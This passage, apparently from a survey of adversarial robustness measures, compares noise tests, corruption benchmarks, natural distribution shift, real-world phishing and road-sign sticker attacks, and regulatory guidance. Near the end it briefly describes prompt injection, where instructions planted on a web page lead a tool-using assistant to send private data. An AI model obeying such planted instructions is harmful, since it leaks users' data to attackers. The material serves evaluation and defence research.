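where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.25$, the error rate is $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2.3%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this noise has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{3072}$, or about 14. It is 28 times as long as the minimal perturbation but causes an error only about once in 44 tries.

Randomized smoothing uses the same relationship in reverse, to convert an error rate into a distance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a linear model misclassifies 1% of the copies made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is then only 0.23 from the original image, although a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away.

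The average distance alone does not determine the error rate under noise. If every input lies at a distance of 0.5, noise of 0.25 causes 2.3% errors. If half the inputs lie at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the error rate is 17%. Nearly all of these errors occur on the closer half. To predict noise errors, an evaluator should apply the formula to each distance and then average the results.

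Loss sensitivity also predicts how much the loss fluctuates under noise. To first order, noise changes the loss by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of $s$ times the length of the input gradient, so the typical fluctuation, averaged over the test set, is $s$ times the loss sensitivity. An attacker's change of the same length as the noise would raise the loss by about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much for an input with $d$ values, or about 55 times as much on CIFAR-10. Since the first-order changes average to zero, any average increase in loss comes from curvature, which loss sensitivity does not measure.

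### How flat real boundaries are

The boundaries of neural networks can bend. For linear classifiers, earlier work had shown that a random change has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to boundaries with limited curvature, which they measure by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction, their proof requires a very nearly flat boundary, with balls whose radius is at least $5d$ times the distance to the boundary, or more than 15,000 times that distance for a CIFAR-10 image.

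They also studied an attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The smallest change that fools the classifier is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimal perturbation, so an attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times this prediction. The smallest subspaces tested had 1% of the input's dimensions, so the results support the formula better for partly random changes than for a single random direction.

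In one demonstration, the researchers altered a picture by adding only shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The words were too faint to see, but they made a network classify the picture as a pineapple.

Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test the link between adversarial distance and errors in noise. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image is 2.33 times that level. They compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error found by PGD. The two were close for most images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances larger than predicted. They conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are both signs that the region of wrong answers lies close to the image.

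They support this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. When $s = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.023$, that distance is 0.5. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance for a given error rate.

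However, the theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, so it does not show that a large distance from the original image guarantees a low error rate under noise. An image could be 0.5 from the nearest error and still have errors almost everywhere beyond that distance. Without an assumption about the shape of the boundary, a distance of 0.5 rules out errors only for changes shorter than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, that means noise with a standard deviation below about 0.009, or roughly 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

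This gap matters for an MNIST network that adversarial training had made robust to small L-infinity changes. Under Gaussian noise of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which alters scattered single pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round pixels at a threshold, much like the simple rounding defence described earlier, and its decision boundary is far from flat.

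Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that ordinary test errors on a controlled visual task tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, where people also have difficulty. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. About 90% of them disappeared when the altered images had to remain realistic examples of the task. A link between adversarial distance and noise error therefore does not imply a link with errors on clean images.

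Testing in noise can also show, without computing a gradient, that an attack may have overstated the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences already known to hide gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Suppose an attack gives a distance of 1.0 for an image. If the boundary is flat, about 0.003% of noisy copies should be misclassified at a noise level of 0.25. If the measured rate is 2.3%, either the boundary bends sharply or the attack has overstated the distance.

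### Stable under noise but open to attack

Passing a noise test is weaker evidence. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a study co-written by the mathematician Desmond Higham, explain how a classifier can withstand large random changes while a small targeted one fools it. They consider a point at distance $r$ from a flat boundary and draw random changes from a ball of radius $\delta$. The probability that one such change crosses the boundary is at most

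$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball with ten times the radius of the minimal perturbation, the limit is about one in ten million.

They then tested this on real networks. For each test image on which a gradient attack could fool the network, they made 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times the attack's size and recorded whether any of them caused an error. The first three rows of the table show medians over several two-class problems. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

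| Images | Input values | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled at random, up to 2 times the size | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | not run | not run | 2.5% |

ImageNet has by far the most input values and, as the theory predicts, the lowest rate of images fooled by noise ten times the size of the adversarial perturbation. But the rates for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are far above the formula's limit. The formula gives each try at most about one chance in ten million of fooling a CIFAR-10 image, so 2,000 tries should fool at most about one image in 5,000, but they fooled 41%. On ImageNet, they should fool practically none. The attack takes its direction from a single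 gradient, so it probably overestimated the distances to the decision boundary. If the true distances on CIFAR-10 were a little more than a third shorter, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate. Curved boundaries may also raise the rates.

These results seem to contradict those of Ford and colleagues because the two groups used noise of different lengths. In the theorem, the noise's length is a fixed multiple of $r$, however many values the input has. Gaussian noise with $s = r/2$ gets longer as the number of values grows. Its length is about $28r$ on CIFAR-10 and $194r$ on ImageNet, but it crosses a flat boundary 2.3% of the time on both.

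Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, certifies robustness using random noise vectors long enough for a nearby boundary to show up in an ordinary sample. Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind need exponentially many samples, but their argument holds for short noise vectors, not the longer ones that randomized smoothing uses.

The warning does apply to routine testing. At a distance of 0.5, a realistic sensor noise of 0.05 would cause an error about once in $10^{23}$ images. A system could run for years under such noise without an error, and an attacker could still fool it with a change shorter than the noise.

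The two groups also disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly lowered accuracy and did not significantly reduce the share of images on which an attack could fool the classifier.

### Blur, fog and contrast

Blur and fog are harder to analyse than noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues accept adversarial distance as a proxy for robustness to random noise, but point out that there is no proper mathematical description of the changes most common corruptions can produce. Corruptions can also be much larger than any minimal perturbation, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that they preserve the true label even when their norm is large.

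Researchers test robustness to noise and blur directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. It measures average performance under corruptions that are the same for every classifier, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the worst-case change for each one.

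Ford and colleagues tested three networks of the same design on CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent set for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on selected corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network trained on images with noise of up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
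| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on noisy images, has mixed effects on blurred ones, and substantially reduces accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast. At the mildest contrast level, the adversarially trained network is 8 points behind the ordinary one, which may largely reflect its lower accuracy on clean images. At the most severe level, its accuracy is 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary network. The overall average doesn't show these losses because it rises by almost five points. A developer of a driving system who chose the network with the better average could get one that does much worse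 in fog.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Noise varies from pixel to pixel, so much of it is high-frequency, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Training on noise or adversarial images made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to changes at the lowest frequencies. When a network improves in one frequency band and gets worse in another, no single distance can predict its errors in both.

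*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports more favourable results. It compared L2 adversarial training with training on noise and with a penalty on the input gradient. Only adversarial training improved accuracy in every broad category of corruption, but all the methods did worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. That is too strong as a general claim, given the results for noise, but it is reasonable to warn that adversarial robustness may not predict robustness to a mixed set of corruptions.

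Even the file format can affect these scores. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network, trained on noise, on two versions of a severe Gaussian noise test that people can hardly tell apart. Its accuracy was 57% when a program applied the noise in memory, but 10% on the published version, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files.

### New photographs

A deployed classifier must also classify photographs of new objects, taken by other people in other places. These are not altered versions of test images, so their difference from the test set can't be measured as a perturbation size. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to find out whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to such photographs.

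Their method controls for ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too. They fit a curve that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the original one, using only models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new set minus this prediction. Its relative robustness is its accuracy on the new set minus the same model's accuracy there before the robustness training.

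Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy get 68% on a new set, and those with 70% get 57%. A defence that lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 70% and leaves it with 60% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 points (60 − 57) and a relative robustness of −8 points (60 − 68). The defended model loses less accuracy on the new photographs than the undefended model does, but it still makes more errors on them.

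On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, ordinary accuracy predicted the results of ordinary models almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. Among the other models, effective robustness under PGD attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). The corresponding correlation for robustness to image corruptions was 0.24. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary accuracy also predicts performance on new satellite and wildlife images, but less well under some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

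Adversarially trained models did gain in two cases. The first was video, where Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among about 20 neighbouring ones. This scoring resembles an attack because it takes the worst case over small changes. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 models.

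The other case was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on it, so it was a real improvement. More training data was the only approach that helped across several natural test sets, but the gains were small and uneven. Taori and colleagues mention one model trained on 300 million images that had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

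### Large pretrained models

Many developers now build classifiers from large networks that others have trained on huge image collections. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models, including such networks, on nine qualities. Models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection were generally more accurate and more robust to corruptions than those trained on standard ImageNet. Among transformers, however, the larger collection reduced adversarial robustness. A developer who chose among those transformers by adversarial robustness alone would have favoured the ones less robust to corruptions.

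Hesse and colleagues also report that adversarial training improves robustness to images from other domains, which seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' results largely because of the choice of test images. Hesse and colleagues used drawings, silhouettes, stylised pictures and ImageNet-R, where a classifier has to rely on shape, and adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. They also divide accuracy on the shifted images by ordinary accuracy, which can favour a weaker model. A model that falls from 80% to 75% keeps 94% of its accuracy, while a model that falls from 90% to 76% keeps only 84%, even though it gets more of the shifted images right.

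OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs, and other researchers have trained versions of it to resist attacks. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a robust version did worse than ordinary CLIP on two sets of difficult natural images. Its accuracy was 34.2% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50, and 31.6% on RTA-100, where misleading words appear in the picture. Lower ordinary accuracy may explain part of this, since the comparison does not adjust for it as Taori and colleagues do.

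*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, by applying a specific change to an image, such as JPEG compression, and measuring how far the model's internal representation of the image moves. This method needs no labels, and it tests the change a user expects instead of the worst one an attacker could find.

Very few studies seem to have correlated either the average minimal perturbation or loss sensitivity directly with errors on shifted data. The closest result for the average minimal perturbation is the correlation of −0.05 from Taori and colleagues, which used accuracy under attacks of a few small fixed sizes instead of an average distance. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) reports a strong correlation between gradient norm and accuracy on shifted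 data, but its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's weights during fine-tuning on the new data. Loss sensitivity uses the gradient with respect to the input, so this result is not evidence about it.

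## Phishing pages and road signs, where attackers ignore the norm

Unlike fog or sensor noise, an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors. Both robustness measures assume that the attacker starts from an input the classifier handles correctly and changes it slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could see, but they could not find a convincing example.

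### Which attackers need a small change

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from a given original | none found | a person comparing the two must see no difference |
| An altered original with the same content | streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | viewers must still enjoy the match |
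| Anything that looks ordinary | a banned visitor disguising their face from a camera while guards watch | the guards must not become suspicious |
| Anything with a certain payload | spam and malware | the advertisement must be readable, or the program must work |
| Anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | only what is physically possible |

A less visible change can still help an attacker, for example by delaying detection. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can use a visible one or start from a different input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for instance, will tolerate a cropped picture.

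Even if an attack had to be invisible, the usual norms would measure visibility badly. Suppose a white stroke on a black digit image is 20 pixels tall and two wide, and it moves one pixel sideways. Twenty pixels turn black and another 20 turn white, so the change has an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of 6.3. Most people would not notice the shift, but its L2 size is more than four times the average of 1.36 at which Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended MNIST network.

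The usual motivating examples also tend to be unconvincing when the attacker has other options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can cover the number plate with something that looks like mud. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

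The paper's simplest attack is to submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 632 of 10,000 unaltered test images, so this takes about 16 tries on average. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier, however much it increases the distance to the decision boundary.

Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and whether they follow the assumed rules. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the ordinary accuracies of the undefended and defended models, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ their accuracies under attack. The defended model makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

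$$q = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (b_1 - b_0)}$$

The ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty had 77.8% ordinary accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the undefended one, and 51.6% under attack, compared with 0%. The break-even share is 6.4/58, or 11%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a break-even share of 7.1%. If attackers use large changes that fool both models equally often, $b_1 - b_0$ is zero and the defence never pays for itself. (The formula also counts every error as equally costly, which is rarely true in security.)

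They then tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. One attack changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Another drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

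Training against a larger radius would not fix this, because a radius large enough to include these altered images would also include images of other digits.

### The pages a phishing detector was unsure about

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords or money.

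*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a study with three of the same researchers, describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a page's appearance with stored pages from well-known brands. If the page closely resembles a brand's page but isn't genuine, the detector's confidence is high and it labels the page as phishing. If confidence is low, it treats the page as harmless. It queues pages in between for staff to inspect.

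In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check. The researchers examined the phishing pages among them to find out what had confused the detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers inspected a small subset of the rest by hand and found techniques that phishers had used for decades. They attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, and found no evidence of adversarial examples made with gradients.

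However, the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it leaves out the most successful attacks, which would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless and kept it out of the queue. Draganovic and colleagues call the 9,000 pages "evasions", but these were uncertain cases sent for checking, not pages that got through unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title. The data also come from a single month in 2022, and better tools may since have made gradient attacks easier.

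The study is still evidence against using pixel distance to measure security here. Most of these pages were not slightly altered versions of an original, so it is unclear what to measure the distance from. Even with a starting page, ordinary design changes produce very large distances. A full-HD screenshot has about 6.2 million colour values. Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 78, while turning a white strip 100 pixels high black across the page, which takes a designer seconds, gives 759.

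The attacker's real constraint is that the victim has to believe the page. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of phishing pages that had got past the detector's strictest threshold, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing. A page can therefore be far from the genuine one in every norm and still deceive people.

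Apruzzese and colleagues argue for measuring an attack by the resources it requires, including the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning attack looks more efficient when measured by queries, although the third-placed team may well have spent less time.

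In principle, the minimal perturbation could be defined by the time or money an attack requires instead of by a norm. The average would then be taken over the least time or money that a successful attack on each input requires. If a subtle change takes 20 hours of work and an obvious one takes five minutes, this measure records five minutes, while the usual one records the size of the subtle change. But time and money spent differ between attackers and change over time, so the average would be hard to reproduce. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that included human effort.

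A deployed classifier is also only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the upper layers can stop most attacks. An attacker may get no useful feedback and may not even know that a classifier is involved. A poor score for the classifier alone can therefore overstate the danger to the whole system.

### Stickers on road signs

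Physical attacks are a middle case, because the attacker often uses gradients but ignores the usual limits on the size of the perturbation. In a sticker attack, the attacker computes a pattern that misleads a network, prints it and puts it on a real sign. An adversarial patch is a similar printed pattern that covers part of the scene.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of a 224 by 224 colour image. If it changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.5, the perturbation is far above the standard ImageNet limits in the RobustBench-style comparisons described earlier.

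| Norm | Size of the patch's change | Standard limit |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,750 | 40 |
| L2 | 43 | 3 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.016 |

A network can be perfectly robust within all three limits and still have no protection against this patch, which costs little more than a colour print to make.

However, an attack that fools a research model may not work on a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work more widely. They tried three attacks, each meant to hide a sign from the car, on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024.

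Car makers do not publish their networks, so the researchers used two publicly available detectors to compute the stickers, hoping the stickers would also fool the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two detectors, gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each three times.

Only two combinations (6.7%) succeeded. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when a sticker made for one model was tried on another. These laboratory rates were a poor guide to which attack would work on a given car. One of the successful attacks had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%, while the attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

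The cars were tested in gentle conditions, at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Three runs are also very few. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

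The researchers also found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still acted on it a minute after it had disappeared, and discarded it only after driving past its position. An attack can therefore make such a car register a false sign by succeeding once, but to hide a real sign it has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

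Suppose a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance keeps it hidden throughout the approach only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 65% of the time, because it only has to work once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network in full.

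They suggest that memory may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate on the cars, but their results only partly fit this explanation. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that was fooled did remember them. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that stickers made for one network often don't work on another.

Most real interference with road signs probably doesn't require adversarial perturbations. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) judges much less sophisticated attacks to be more likely and just as hard to defend against.

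### Text and systems that use tools

An image can change by any small amount, but text changes in whole characters or words. Researchers can measure the distance between two texts by counting edits, but they don't agree on which edits to count, and the counts don't track changes in meaning well. The table compares three edits of "The film was good".

| Edited text | Characters edited | Words edited | Meaning |
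|---|---|---|---|
| The film was goood | 1 | 1 | same |
| The film was not good | 4 | 1 | reversed |
| The movie was good | 5 | 1 | same |

A classifier that keeps its answer for every edit of up to five characters handles the "movie" edit correctly but gets the "not good" edit wrong. Measuring edits by the number of words changed instead treats them as equal. Tramèr and colleagues described the same problem for images, and in text, changing a single word is enough to cause it.

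One can still compute an average minimal perturbation after choosing a distance. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten permitted substitutes, there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three words. A straight step towards the boundary, like the one DeepFool takes, would usually end at a point that doesn't correspond to any text, so the search has to move between real sentences.

Loss sensitivity has a more basic difficulty with text, because words are discrete and the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Language models convert each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and software can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But nearly any small change to an embedding gives one that matches no token. The gradient predicts the effect of these small changes, and the loss after substituting even the nearest real token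 may be quite different.

The rescaling problem also arises here. If a developer multiplies all the embeddings by ten and divides the weights applied to them by ten, the model's answers stay the same, but its gradient with respect to the embeddings becomes ten times smaller.

Systems that act through tools raise further problems. If an assistant can read web pages and send emails, an attacker might place instructions on a page, hoping the assistant will follow them and send private data. The attacker writes these instructions from scratch and has no reason to keep them short or similar to anything else. The assistant also responds with a series of actions, so an evaluator first has to decide which actions count as an error.

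Many of these systems choose their output partly at random, so the same input can be safe in one run and harmful in the next. Such an input does not lie on a fixed side of a decision boundary. If the harmful action occurs in 1% of runs, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. This risk can be described by a success rate at a stated number of attempts, but not by the distance to a decision boundary.

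Evaluators therefore tend to report how often specified attacks succeed and how well the system does its normal work. *Auto-ART* found that no single procedure covers both these systems and ordinary classifiers. A low success rate, like a large measured distance, may only mean that the attacks were poor.

### The case for keeping the norm

Norm-based tests are still useful here. If an attacker can make every change within a given norm limit, and other changes as well, the classifier's accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its robust accuracy at that limit. For example, if robust accuracy is 20%, the attacker can cause errors on at least 80% of inputs, while a robust accuracy of 90% guarantees only that the attacker can cause errors on at least 10%. We can therefore draw conclusions about a much wider range of attackers from a low score than from a high one.

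The argument holds only if the attacker can make the small changes. An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign does not, because distance, light and the camera all alter what the network receives. Small-norm robustness is not strictly necessary to defend against the second attacker.

Norms also make results easy to check. Despite their criticism, Gilmer and colleagues note that three re-evaluations together found 18 defences less robust than their developers had reported. Those corrections were possible because the original papers had stated exactly which changes they allowed. Under a looser rule, such as "the image must not look suspicious", the developers could have argued that the new attacks broke it.

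A norm limit also lets an evaluator test millions of altered images without human labelling, provided the limit is small enough that no change within it alters the correct class. This was the method's original purpose. Goodfellow, who helped introduce it and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. So far, that has largely not happened. The best defences train directly on the measured changes and, as Gilmer and colleagues report, seem not to generalise to other kinds of attack.

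In the same paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary test errors. They hold that a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He replies that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A single gradient step reliably finds an error on most undefended networks, even though such errors take up so little of the space that random testing would almost never find them. Sutton and colleagues' experiments with random changes support him on this point.

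Sometimes a norm does match what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues accept its use in some work on spam, where there is a realistic reason to limit the number of changed features. Malware detection could be similar if the features are hard for an attacker to alter. In each case, someone has to show why the attacker would stay within the limit.

### What official guidance asks for

Neither average is a general legal or official requirement in the United States or the European Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current guide to attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. The guide contains a taxonomy of attacks and defences and a glossary, but no test procedure with a required score. Vassilev and colleagues intend this common language to inform other standards and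 future practice guides.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals more directly with measuring the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys methods, and its second covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Those proofs are closer to a certified radius for each input than to an average over a test set. The series appears to let users choose the property and threshold rather than prescribe either average.

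Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, but it contains no norm, radius or formula. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

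Technical standards are meant to supply the details. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects. The comment period for the relevant draft, prEN 18229-2, closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the entry from the Serbian standards body ISS. A separate draft on cybersecurity entered its enquiry stage in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

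To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the formal vote on a draft standard if the enquiry ends positively, and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company that follows the published standard can benefit from a presumption that it complies with the law only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and submitted it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Until then, a developer who reports a large average minimal perturbation or a low loss sensitivity has to explain separately why that figure is relevant to the duty in Article 15.
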